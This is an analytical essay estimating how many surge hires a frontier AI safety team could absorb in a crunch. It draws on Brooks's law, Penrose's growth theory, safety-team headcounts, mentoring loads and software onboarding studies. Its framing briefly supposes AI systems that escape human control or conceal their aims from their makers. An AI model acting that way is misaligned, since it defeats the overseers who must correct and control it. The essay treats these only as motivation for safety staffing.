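# Estimating how many newcomers a frontier AI safety team could usefully absorb in a crunch

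## What is being estimated, and why might extra people not help?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Their safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities, study whether the models pursue the goals their makers intended, and build safeguards. Many people in the field expect this work to become urgent suddenly, shortly before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society. A company may then want to add many people to its safety team within a few weeks, which is known as surge hiring. The aim here is to estimate how many of them the team could usefully take on.

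A safety team can usefully absorb only so many newcomers in a crunch, because they take up the existing team's time. A newcomer here is anyone who joins in the surge, however senior they were elsewhere. Newcomers have to learn the company's code, models and unwritten habits from experienced members, who would otherwise be doing the urgent work themselves. A bigger team also spends more of its time keeping everyone informed. If the emergency ends before the newcomers' work makes up for the lost time, the team would have got more done without them.

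### The crunch

A crunch is a period of weeks to about a year in which a team must do urgent safety work before somebody deploys a very capable AI system or the system escapes human control. Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described such a period in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit.

Cotra's account begins when AI does all or nearly all of the AI research at a leading company. Progress expected to take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months. At first the systems are not very dangerous and humans can still direct them, but by the end they may be beyond anyone's control. In between, they are good enough to speed up safety research a great deal. Cotra wants companies to put as much AI labour as they can into that research and other protective work, such as defence against cyberattacks and engineered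 diseases. By her reading, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this in their safety plans.

The plan needs a window of at least six months or a year. If AI went from general competence to extreme superintelligence in days or weeks, nobody would have time to respond, so hiring wouldn't help. Cotra's default picture is about 12 months, which Wiblin, who interviewed her, summarized as "perhaps a year or less".

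Cotra talks mainly about AI labour, but part of her worry also applies to people. She thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies never move that labour to safety. They have not published what share of their AI or human labour they would move, and they will be under strong pressure from competitors. She guesses that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able AI workers might put 100 of them on safety. She also doubts that a large corporation can change course abruptly, as surge hiring would require, and would like to see the effort rise in steps beforehand.

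According to an argument that circulated among safety researchers in 2025, experiments at that time were weak substitutes for work on models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if deployed carelessly, which did not yet exist. Perhaps 90 percent of the work that matters would therefore fall between the day a company trained the first such model and the day it began using the model internally. Delay in that interval would cost on the order of a billion dollars of revenue a day, and rivals would be close behind. The company might also have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field had in 2025. Their hours would be so scarce that months of earlier preparation would be worthwhile if it saved them days, or even hours.

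The 90 percent and the billion dollars are guesses. Surge hiring looks attractive in this argument because there are few researchers inside the company and many outside, so the obvious remedy is to bring some of them in. There is some sign that hours are already short. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time to study models before release. But the article attributes this to the pace of development and the soaring price of computing power, and extra staff would not obviously relieve either.

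Not everyone accepts the premise. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 forum post, suggests that people who expect most of the relevant work to happen at crunch time may just lack ideas for work to do now, though it grants that their reasoning has some logic. A more practical objection is that a crunch may have no clear start. The argument about scarce hours assumes that a company trains a dangerous model and deploys it at some later date. Companies may instead keep adding and swapping parts in a system made of several models and tools, and realize only much later that the system had become dangerous.

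The end of 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a crunch has begun. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated AI development at Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. It adds that, on some views, AI could be training its own more powerful successors without human help by the summer of 2027. Cotra made predictions in January and found within weeks that they were too cautious, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. But Ruthenis writes in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* that "I don't think we're in the crunch time", arguing that deep learning still needs far more data than humans do to acquire a given ability. A company whose managers disagree in this way will probably start hiring late, and each week of delay leaves newcomers less time to become useful.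 Any calculation has to assume a start date and a deadline that a real team would not have.

### Brooks's law

The classic case against adding people in a hurry comes from ordinary software work. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an outrageous oversimplification, but he gave specific reasons for it.

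A newcomer's ramp-up time is how long they take, from their first day, to reach their settled level of output. If ramp-up takes longer than the time left, they won't reach that level before the deadline. Somebody also has to teach each newcomer the technology, the goals, the strategy and the plan of work, so the total teaching work rises in proportion to the number who join.

Communication can rise faster than that. If each person's part of the work has to be coordinated separately with every other person's, *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who need to consult one another. Five people make 10 pairs and ten people make 45. If each pair needs to talk for half an hour a week, each member of a team of five spends two hours a week talking, and each member of a team of ten spends four and a half. Brooks applied this formula only to work whose parts need this separate coordination. People picking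 cotton hardly need to talk, so ten of them pick about ten times as much as one.

His worked example shows these effects. A staff-month (his "man-month") is the work one experienced member does in a month. Three people take on a job of 12 staff-months, due in four months. After two months they have finished only the work planned for the first, so 9 staff-months remain with two months left. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them while the other two carry on, which leaves 7 staff-months. In the fourth month all five work at full output and do 5 of those, so the job still misses its deadline, with 2 staff-months left to do.

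In the same example, the three would have done 6 staff-months of work in the last two months before the deadline if no one had joined. With the newcomers, the team does 2 in the first month and 5 in the second, which makes 7. The newcomers produced 2 staff-months and teaching them took 1, so the team gained 1. If the deadline had fallen a month earlier, the team would have done 1 staff-month less than without them.

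Brooks also argued that dividing a three-person job again among five people wastes some finished work and makes testing take longer. With these effects included, he judged that the product would be just as late as if no one had joined. By his numbers, three people would have finished at the end of the fifth month. By then the enlarged team could have done 12 staff-months of work, when only 9 were required. Re-division and extra testing would therefore have to use up the other 3, a quarter of the size of the original job. That is possible, but Brooks's conclusion depends mostly on it, and he offered no measurement of it.

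McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, raised a different objection to the example. He argued that the law holds only if existing staff lose more work to training newcomers than the newcomers eventually contribute, and he thought a month of training was absurd for a project that three people had begun two months before. He added that late projects are usually much later than their managers believe. A team that thinks it has three weeks left often has six months, which is ample time for new people to contribute more than their training takes up.

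Neither point fully applies to a safety team in a crunch. Such a team may have years of accumulated tools and knowledge, so a month of training is plausible. And when a software project runs late, its newcomers get extra time. In a crunch, the deadline may depend on a competitor's release or a model's behaviour, so it may not move even if the safety work is unfinished.

### Three meanings of "absorb"

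The quantity that matters is the net gain, which is what newcomers produce before the crunch ends, minus the time experienced members spend teaching and supervising them and the time the whole team loses to extra coordination. It can be measured in staff-months and may be negative.

"How many could the team absorb?" can then refer to three numbers. The first is the number of newcomers that gives the largest net gain. The second is the break-even number, at which the net gain has fallen back to zero. The third is the mentoring cap, the most people the team can teach at once given how much of its experienced members' time it is willing to use for teaching.

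An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose each of *n* newcomers adds 1 staff-month of work before the deadline, after subtracting the time spent teaching them, and crowding reduces the team's output by 0.05*n*² staff-months. The square approximates the growth in the number of pairs of people. The net gain is then *n* − 0.05*n*² staff-months.

| Newcomers | Output after teaching costs | Loss to crowding | Net gain |
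|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 31.25 | −6.25 |

The gain is largest at 10 newcomers and gone at 20. Between those points, each additional person still looks busy and finishes work, but the team gets less done with each arrival. At 15, a manager who checked only whether the surge had helped overall would see a positive figure and conclude that hiring had gone well, although the team would have gained more by stopping at 10.

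For that reason, the first number, the one with the largest net gain, is the useful one for deciding how many offers to make. In this example, a company that treated break-even as a target would hire twice as many people as it should and end up with no net gain. The mentoring cap changes the best number only if it is below 10. If the team could teach only 8 people, the best number would be 8, and if it could teach 30, the best number would still be 10.

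The curve is also fairly flat near its top. Hiring 8 or 12 people gives a net gain of 4.8 staff-months, compared with 5 for the ideal 10. If real teams behave at all like this, being off by a fifth would lose little of the gain, which is useful because the inputs to the estimate are rough.

### What staff-months leave out

Brooks objected mainly to the man-month as a unit. He wrote that a project's cost varies with the number of people multiplied by the number of months, but its progress does not. Subtracting the time spent on teaching and coordination answers only part of this objection, because a staff-month of safety work doesn't produce a fixed amount of safety.

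Some problems depend on one good idea. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model is concealing its aims, 50 more staff-months of competent engineering may bring the answer no closer. More people do raise the chance that one of them has the idea, and a newcomer from another field might be likelier to have it than a tired veteran. But that chance doesn't rise steadily with hours worked, so an estimate in staff-months will sometimes overstate what newcomers add and sometimes understate it.

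Other work counts only when it is complete. Suppose a company needs a test of its safeguards before it can decide whether to deploy a model, and the test takes 100 staff-months. A team that can supply only 92 by the deadline would have no result. A surge that added a net 5 staff-months would be worth nothing, while one that added 8 would be worth the whole test. Some tasks also have steps that must be done in order, and extra people can't shorten those at all, just as, in Brooks's comparison, assigning more women can't shorten a nine-month pregnancy.

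The measure also leaves out mistakes. McConnell mentions new hires whose errors set a whole project back. In safety work, an error that nobody catches may be worse, such as a faulty test that a dangerous model passes. Hours spent on that test would still count as output. Staff-months are defensible as a first step, since a surge that loses working time overall would need some other strong justification, but a net gain in staff-months is weaker evidence that the surge made anyone safer.

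There appears to be no published estimate for a frontier company's safety team, under any of the three meanings. The nearest policy work is LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), which concerns bringing technical experts into the US government during an AI-related national security crisis. The obstacles it describes are mostly in recruitment: conflict-of-interest rules that are especially hard on people with stock options, hiring managers who lack the technical knowledge to judge candidates, and agencies that may compete for the same few experts. A company would avoid some of these obstacles but would still have to decide what to do with people once they arrived.

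The closest estimate comes from software and is half a century old. A note in *The Mythical Man-Month* cites V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who estimated that a large project can sustain growth of 30 percent a year. Faster growth creates strain that starts to damage the informal structure through which people communicate. For a team of 40, that limit would be 12 people in a year, or about six in a six-month crunch. But the estimate is for sustained growth, and a team facing a short emergency might reasonably accept strain that would ruin it over several years.

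## How large are frontier safety teams, and how many newcomers can each member teach?

The number of newcomers a team can teach depends on how many experienced members it has and how much of their time each newcomer takes. Public figures for both are poor. The frontier companies don't routinely publish the size of their safety teams, and two outside estimates made less than a year apart differ by more than a factor of four.

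### Counting safety staff

The lower estimate comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists about 70 organisations doing technical AI safety research and the number of full-time staff at each. McAleese estimated each number by looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then making what he called an intuitive guess. A separate list for governance work adds 10 people at OpenAI and 10 at Google DeepMind.

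The higher estimate is from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who described it as rough in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. The summary also lists about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If these figures are from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

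| Company | McAleese, 2025 (technical staff) | Olson, March 2026, as Mentat reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | about 170 together with Google DeepMind (inferred) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | see Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| Meta | 5 | not counted |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |

At the three companies on both lists, McAleese counted 85 people and Olson about 370. Hiring in the months between the two counts could explain some of the gap, but it could explain all of it only if OpenAI's safety staff had grown thirteenfold. A difference in definition is more likely. McAleese counted teams that work full-time on advancing technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Olson did not disclose her method, and Mentat points out that a "safety" role could also mean attacking models to find their weaknesses, policing misuse by customers, or writing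 policy. A company may employ many more people in those jobs than in research.

Several readers disputed McAleese's numbers in the comments. One was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few people. McAleese replied that he could be underestimating both because they had grown rapidly, and that counting staff who work on safety only some of the time might add a good deal to the totals. Another reader put Google DeepMind's team at more than 40.

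A third reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had risen since his previous analysis in 2022. The reader argued that if McAleese kept finding people he had missed, the 2025 totals were probably too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese attributed the rise partly to a change of method. He used to assume that each organisation had grown steadily from one person, but now applied its present size to every past year, which would inflate the old figures without affecting the 2025 ones. But he had also added organisations that he previously left out, which is the kind of omission the reader had in mind.

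The companies have not settled the question of team size since then. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe two years of work by Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team but don't give its size. They add that the team once did much of Google's work on severe risks from its own models, and that this work now involves "a huge number of teams across Google".

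OpenAI's safety staff have also become harder to count. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety left. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. On either account, the people doing this work are spread across several groups, and a count by team name would miss some of them.

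### Why 40?

McAleese puts Anthropic's safety team at 40 people. Google DeepMind's AGI alignment and frontier safety groups had between 30 and 50 people in August 2024, depending on where one drew the boundary and excluding people working on the safety of present-day products. Forty is also the middle of that range.

Forty people is also a believable size for a group that shares tools, plans and teachers, which matters more here than matching any one company's total. A department of 200 would probably consist of several such groups, each taking in its own newcomers. Multiplying the teaching capacity of a team of 40 by five would give a first guess for the department, but the same shortcut would be unsafe for estimating coordination overhead.

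The figure may be out of date for some companies. In a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind's safety team judged that Anthropic's safety team was already substantially larger than its own, and Anthropic has grown a great deal since then. A team of 15, by contrast, would have so few teachers that losing one or two could disrupt the whole plan.

### How many people can a senior researcher supervise?

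In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, whose fellowship pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, for-profit safety organisations, government bodies and funders. Their main complaint was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Even organisations with money to hire find that each senior researcher can mentor only "a limited number of juniors before quality degrades".

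The study does not give that number. By its own description, it is a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and MATS chose the organisations based on its own understanding of the field. It also doesn't separate the answers of frontier companies from those of small nonprofits, which may have one or two senior people and no training staff. MATS also has some interest in the subject, because it trains the juniors whom these organisations hesitate to hire.

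Still, the organisations behave as though the limit is real. They turn away promising people and look for experienced researchers who can set their own direction and contribute right away. An employer with spare teaching time would have less reason to be this selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field from roughly the previous three years, also concludes that senior researchers are the scarce group. It relies partly on the MATS interviews, so it is only partly independent evidence.

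The review suggests that a good research manager needn't be a great researcher. A team might therefore ease the shortage by giving some of the teaching to people who are not doing its most urgent technical work. But research managers are also hard to find, and one from outside the company could not explain its code to newcomers.

MATS Research found that some larger organisations had room for more people but could not hire them because of internal headcount rules, so supervision isn't always the constraint. To put safety research into production systems, frontier companies rely heavily on engineers they already employ, who know the systems and standards. A surge could draw on these engineers, who would be new to the safety team but would need less teaching than people who had never seen the company's code.

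### Evidence from outside mentoring

Some safety researchers at frontier companies also supervise people outside them, often through fellowships such as MATS. Their experience roughly indicates how many people one researcher can guide alongside a full-time job. Google DeepMind reported in a 2025 post that around 10 members of its safety team did substantial external mentoring and had supervised about 50 outside researchers over the previous year, producing about 25 papers.

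That is five researchers per mentor in a year, but probably not five at once. If each project lasted three months, as fellowship projects commonly do, each mentor had an average of 1.25 researchers at any time. The post doesn't include the hours mentors spent. If they spent a tenth of their working time on this, each outside researcher took up 0.08 of a mentor's working time. If they spent a fifth, the figure is 0.16. To reach 0.3, mentors would have had to spend three-eighths of their time on outside researchers, which seems too much for anyone with a demanding job at the company. With longer projects, each mentor would have had more researchers at once, so the same mentoring time would come to even less per researcher.

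A newcomer inside the company would probably take more of a mentor's time than this. The mentors could choose projects that suit outsiders. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, explain that the team often has ideas that gain little from being done inside a frontier company and can be better done externally. The people working on them don't have to learn the internal code, and if one project fails the others can carry on. A newcomer in a crunch would be changing tools that colleagues use every day, perhaps in a system that is about to go into service, so somebody would have to check the work closely. There were also about two outside researchers for every paper, so a mentor could often advise two people in one meeting.

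Fellows are a highly selected group, too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on its author's unpublished research, that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. It still forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026. A team of 40 recruiting from this group is therefore unlikely to run out of plausible candidates, but it may struggle to tell which of them need little supervision. In a surge, the company would have to decide within weeks, and some organisations told MATS Research that even three months is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

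However, many fellows are early in their careers, while a surge might bring in engineers with ten years' experience who ask fewer and better questions. They would still have to learn how the team works, but they might learn it faster.

### Penrose's limit on growth

The economist Edith Penrose gave a general account of this problem in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). A company needs managers to plan an expansion and to run the larger business that results. It can hire managers from outside, but they can't work well together until they have gained experience of the company and one another. They gain it by working with the existing managers, whose limited time therefore restricts how much the company can expand in any given period. This doesn't limit how large the company can eventually become, because the new managers, once experienced, can help with the next expansion.

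In a safety team, the experienced members play the role of Penrose's managers. If the team can spend a quarter of its time teaching and each newcomer takes up 0.3 of a person's time, it can teach a group 83 percent of its own size at once. Once trained, some of those newcomers can teach others, so a team that starts early can grow much larger than one that tries to do all its hiring in a single round. A crunch may leave time for only one round.

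The growth of whole AI companies looks like a counterexample. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). That is growth of about 8.6 percent a month, or 64 percent every six months. Figures from The Information imply a similar pace, with about 300 employees in December 2023 and about 3,000 on a page updated in May 2026.

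Google DeepMind's safety groups are a closer comparison. They grew by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent between January and August 2024. The table shows how many newcomers a team of 40 would add at these rates and at the 30 percent a year that Vyssotsky thought a large project could sustain.

| Rate of growth | Newcomers in six months, team of 40 |
|---|---|
| Vyssotsky's limit for large projects | about 6 |
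| Google DeepMind's safety groups, 2023 | about 7 |
| Google DeepMind's safety groups, January to August 2024 | about 11 |
| Anthropic as a whole, end of 2024 to September 2026 | about 26 |

Anthropic withstood the strain. EconoTimes reports that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. But revenue depends on the quality of the models and customer demand, so it is weak evidence that each new employee became productive quickly. Many of the recruits presumably worked in sales, support and other jobs that need little contact with the research teams. The growth also continued for years, so each intake could teach the next. Anthropic's growth is compatible with Penrose's argument, but it suggests that the limit can be much higher than Vyssotsky's figure.

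Departures also add to the number of newcomers a team must teach. According to data from the firm Zeki, cited in Fortune (2026), in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 research and advanced-engineering staff for every one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. At Google DeepMind the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. At a ratio of 2, half of new hires replace people who left, so the company has to teach two people to grow by one. It also loses a teacher if the person who left was experienced. These figures describe whole companies, and the ratios for their safety teams could be quite different.

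Rohin Shah, the head of Google DeepMind's safety team, has come close to naming a limit. In a footnote to Google DeepMind's 2025 post, he guessed that expanding the team by less than 25 percent would be about ten times as valuable as expanding its computing power by the same percentage. Above 25 percent, he added, the value of an additional person can become negative if the team grows quickly enough. The net gain is largest at the point where that value turns negative. For a team of 40, 25 percent is 10 people.

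Shah didn't explain where the 25 percent came from or how short the time would have to be. His remark means that harm becomes possible somewhere beyond the tenth person, not necessarily at the eleventh. His own team's record suggests that a team can absorb somewhat more than 25 percent. The groups had grown by 37 percent in under eight months, equivalent to about 15 people for a team of 40, and half a year later he said people were still by far the team's biggest shortage.

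### The mentoring load

The mentoring load is the share of one experienced member's time that a newcomer uses during ramp-up. A load of 0.3 is 12 hours of a 40-hour week, which might be an hour a day answering questions, four hours a week reviewing the newcomer's work, two planning it and one fixing mistakes. The load is an average over the whole ramp-up, and the first weeks would probably take more time.

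The estimates from outside mentoring, 0.08 and 0.16, are probably too low for the reasons above. In Brooks's example, one person trains two others full-time, which gives a load of 0.5. The example is invented, but half a person is a sensible upper value for someone who joins a complicated project and needs close attention. A range of 0.1 to 0.5 covers both cases. An engineer who moves from another part of the company might be near the bottom, and a junior researcher who has never worked with large models might be near the top.

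The choice within that range has a large effect on the mentoring cap, as these figures for a team of 40 show.

| Mentoring load | Newcomers per full-time teacher | Cap if the team spends 10% of its time teaching | Cap if it spends 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 13 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 20 |

These caps assume that everyone can teach and that the work divides neatly among them. But some people teach badly, and others may be needed on an urgent problem that only they understand. If only 10 of the 40 taught, and each spent half their time on it, the cap at a load of 0.3 would be 16 newcomers.

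The load also leaves out the time spent on hiring. At Google DeepMind, a candidate who passes the first screening has about four interviews and then perhaps more to match them with a team, according to Farquhar and Shah. If the company interviews five people at this stage for each one it hires, and each of the four interviews takes two hours of an experienced member's time, including the write-up, then each hire takes 40 hours, or a quarter of a staff-month. The whole process usually lasts at least a couple of months, which would use up a third of a six-month crunch unless the company had started earlier or found a faster way to choose.

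The later calculations assume a central value of 0.3, the midpoint of a range. The lower end is based on a reported number of outside researchers and a guess at their mentors' hours, and the upper end comes from an invented example. The MATS interviews suggest that supervision is scarce, but they would fit a load of 0.15 or 0.45 equally well. A company could get a much better figure by asking experienced members of its safety team to record how many hours they spend on each recent arrival over a month or two.

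## How long does a newcomer take to become useful?

At a mentoring load of 0.3, the team spends 0.3 staff-months teaching a newcomer who learns the work in one month, and 1.8 teaching one who needs six months. The length of the ramp-up therefore matters as much as the load. Published ramp-up times range from a month to most of a year, partly because people have different milestones in mind.

### Three milestones

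A newcomer's first contribution may be a one-line correction, merged in their first week. It takes longer for them to produce more than their colleagues lose by spending time teaching them, and usually longer still to reach parity, which means matching an experienced colleague's output.

Managers tend to measure onboarding by how soon a newcomer delivers something, which can be several months before the newcomer is productive. In HackerNoon's *Engineer Onboarding*, a writer from the software start-up Swimm recalls asking team leads how long their onboarding took. Most gave the time until a new engineer's first delivery, then immediately agreed that onboarding didn't end there. *Assessing New Hires' Programming Productivity Through UMETRIX* (2023) followed 96 new hires through an industry training programme. Some of the companies let them contribute to the product after two weeks, but the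 strongest group took about 14 weeks on average to become productive, and the middle group took 18 to 24. Another six people could not deliver their features or fixes on time.

In a crunch, the most important date is when newcomers begin to add more work than their colleagues lose by helping them. Studies of new developers rarely measure this, because most record only the newcomer's output or opinions and not the hours colleagues spend helping.

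### New hires at Microsoft

Some of the most detailed data come from Microsoft. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues analysed code records from eight product groups, including Windows, Office and Azure, with several thousand developers in total. They measured how long new hires took to make their first check-in (a change to the main version of the product) and to reach the median output of existing employees in their group, counted in check-ins, lines changed and files changed.

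According to the study's chart, new hires made up 14, 17, 18, 22, 24, 24, 26 and 49 percent of the developers in the eight groups. A team of 40 experienced people would reach 49 percent by adding 38 newcomers. But the product releases in the study lasted two to four years, so a group could reach that share without a surge in hiring.

The typical new hire made a first check-in quickly, after 4 to 10 percent of the longest time anyone took. Matching existing employees in the number of check-ins took much longer, and matching them in the number of files changed took about twice as long again. This is probably because a developer can make many small changes within one familiar part of a product, but needs to understand how the parts fit together to make changes across many files.

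The timing of a new hire's first check-in was a poor predictor of how long they then took to ramp up. Most of the correlations were weak, and most were negative, meaning that a later first check-in tended to go with a shorter ramp-up afterwards. Some people may do more of their learning before they change anything. Hires with at least a year's experience took about 20 percent longer than beginners to make a first check-in, and about 22 percent longer to match colleagues in files changed. They may have received harder tasks, but the study did not test this.

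Rastogi and colleagues sent a survey to 1,189 developers who had been at the company for 6 to 13 months, and 411 completed it. Developers said that they ramped up faster if they already knew the programming languages and tools, asked questions without waiting to be prompted, and had a mentor, although answers about mentors differed in two of the groups. Old code, code that depended on other people's work, and waiting for access permissions all delayed the first check-in. Poor documentation also delayed it, according to 267 of the 405 people who answered that question, but 75 said that it brought the first check-in forward, perhaps because some misread the question.

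New hires also reported that the most helpful colleagues were those who had recently ramped up. A steadily growing team will have a few such people when a surge begins, but one that has hired nobody for a year will have none.

Rastogi and colleagues published only relative durations and withheld the units of time for confidentiality, so we can't get a number of weeks from their study.

### Durations in weeks and months

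Other studies give durations, but most come from interviews. For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), Ju, Sajnani and colleagues interviewed 32 Microsoft developers who had recently joined a team and 15 managers who had recently taken someone on. Ten of the managers considered independence the final checkpoint, and two described their timetables in detail. *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) reports shorter times from interviews with developers themselves. One experienced developer felt confident after a month and fully in control after two. Those with little or no work experience generally needed at least a month more.

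| Stage | Time from the first day | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixes | First week | A Microsoft manager |
| Confident in the work | 1 month | An experienced developer |
| In full control of the work | 2 months | The same developer |
| Can design something or add a feature thoughtfully | 3–4 months | A second Microsoft manager |
| Works independently | 6 months | The second manager |
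| Expert in one area of the product | About 4–10 months | The first manager |

The two managers described what they expected and had not timed anybody. The developer reported feeling in control after two months, but that feeling can come well before parity. Still, the answers are reasonably consistent with an experienced person doing useful work within one to three months and becoming independent at around six.

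Working conditions can shift these dates. *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, from DX, a company that measures software teams, summarizes research at Google by Collin Green, Ciera Jaspan and colleagues. The researchers checked measures of coding speed and output against more than 3,000 new engineers' ratings of their own progress on 17 tasks. When Google moved to remote onboarding at the start of the pandemic, new engineers took three to six weeks longer to ramp up, which would add between a quarter and a half to a three-month ramp-up. A company that hires remote workers for its surge should expect some delay of this kind.

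Newcomers may also need to learn new skills when their work changes. In *Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency* (2026), the share of developers hampered by a lack of technical knowledge fell to 11.1 percent in the ninth week, then returned to 29.6 percent in the tenth. New demands or a change of project could explain the rebound. The size of the effect is uncertain because the percentages would fit a sample as small as 27 people, in which case the increase would represent only five people. But priorities change in a crunch, and a newcomer who has just learned one part of the work may find that the team no longer needs it.

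Teams under pressure often don't ease newcomers in. In the study by Ju and colleagues, four of the six developers who had joined such teams were given whatever task was next in order of priority. One enjoyed it because everyone was too busy to mind his questions or mistakes. Another had no confidence that she could do an urgent task. Both managers who assigned work this way paired newcomers with an experienced developer. This produces useful work sooner but raises the mentoring load, so an estimate that assumes both a very short ramp-up and a very low mentoring load is probably too optimistic.

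### Does safety research take longer to learn?

No frontier company or safety organisation appears to have published ramp-up times for its own safety staff. The nearest measurement comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which METR gave outside contractors several small jobs from its own code base. On the four jobs with times for both groups, the contractors took 5.5 to 18.6 times as long as the code's maintainers. One job took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors were experienced professionals, but they often didn't know the tools and techniques this code used.

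*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* likens the contractors to new hires on their first day. On that reading, a skilled newcomer starts at 5 to 18 percent of an experienced member's speed. But the jobs were tiny, and someone who needs an hour to get oriented will look very slow on a five-minute job. One reader replied that the gap would shrink on longer work. A job that takes an informed person one month might take a newcomer two months, or six in a difficult field, including the time spent learning. These figures are a guess, but they imply one to five months of learning.

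METR's experiment also shows that judgement depends on familiarity. Contractors' marks for the finished jobs correlated at only 50 to 60 percent, compared with 88 to 91 percent for marks from different maintainers. If this holds for safety work, newcomers can't take over reviewing soon.

Newcomers doing research also need "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, size projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance. The organisations interviewed by MATS Research wanted people who had it, and MATS calls it perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to develop. It probably takes longer to acquire than familiarity with a code base because feedback is slower. A programmer can often find out the same day whether a fix works, but a researcher may need weeks to discover that an experiment was not worth running. If each experiment takes two weeks, a newcomer who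 runs them one after another will see only six results in three months.

In the study by Ju and colleagues, some managers gave new developers loosely defined work, such as exploring an uncertain technical question, which resembles research more than fixing bugs does. Two of these developers had not delivered anything when the researchers interviewed them, up to three months after joining. One felt pressure because he could not deliver as often as his colleagues.

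But not every newcomer needs research taste at the start. MATS found that safety organisations currently prefer researchers who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. If an experienced member chooses the experiments, a newcomer can be useful after learning the tools and the team's standards. Onboarding times from software teams seem a fair guide for such newcomers, but they are probably too short for anyone expected to set a direction, unless that person already has good judgement.

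### Four kinds of newcomer

An engineer moved from elsewhere in the same company should have the shortest ramp-up, but the Microsoft records can't be used to check this because Rastogi and colleagues counted internal transfers as existing employees. Ju and colleagues cite earlier work in which onboarding took more than six months even for developers from within the company. For a good engineer joining a project with clear tasks, six weeks is a plausible guess, a little below the two months that the experienced developer needed in a new job.

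A former fellow of the team knows some of its members and how they choose and judge experiments. The closest evidence is about interns. A later paper with the same main title, *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues, 2017), found that new hires who had been interns did better than others at first, and that this advantage shrank over time but did not disappear. Fellows may have a smaller head start than interns because their projects often avoid the internal code. Two months seems a reasonable estimate of how long a former fellow would take to become useful.

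A senior researcher from outside may have excellent judgement but not know the company's code or models. The Microsoft results give reason to doubt that seniority shortens the ramp-up, at least when it is measured by code. Three months allows about as long as the second Microsoft manager expected a newcomer to need before designing something thoughtfully. Someone who mainly reviews plans and results might be valuable within weeks.

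A capable person new to the field has the most to learn. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a recruiting post from Anthropic's early years, Jones guessed that someone who knew the relevant mathematics would need a few months of full-time work to learn machine learning. They would then have to learn the team's own software, and the post put the code behind such a team's experiments at hundreds of thousands to millions of lines. If each step takes three months, the total is six. Anthropic's recruiting page *Shape how AI meets the world* states that about half of the company's technical staff had no machine learning experience before joining. Plenty of people evidently make the change, but the page doesn't report how long they took, and Anthropic chose them carefully.

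| Newcomer | Plausible ramp-up | Plausible range | Best available support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer from the same company | 1.5 months | 1–3 months | Guess, from one developer's account of a new job |
| Former fellow of the team | 2 months | 1–4 months | Guess; Rastogi and colleagues measured a head start for interns |
| Senior researcher from outside | 3 months | 2–6 months | Guess, from one manager's expectations |
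| Capable person new to the field | 6 months | 4–9 months | Guess, partly from Jones's own guess |

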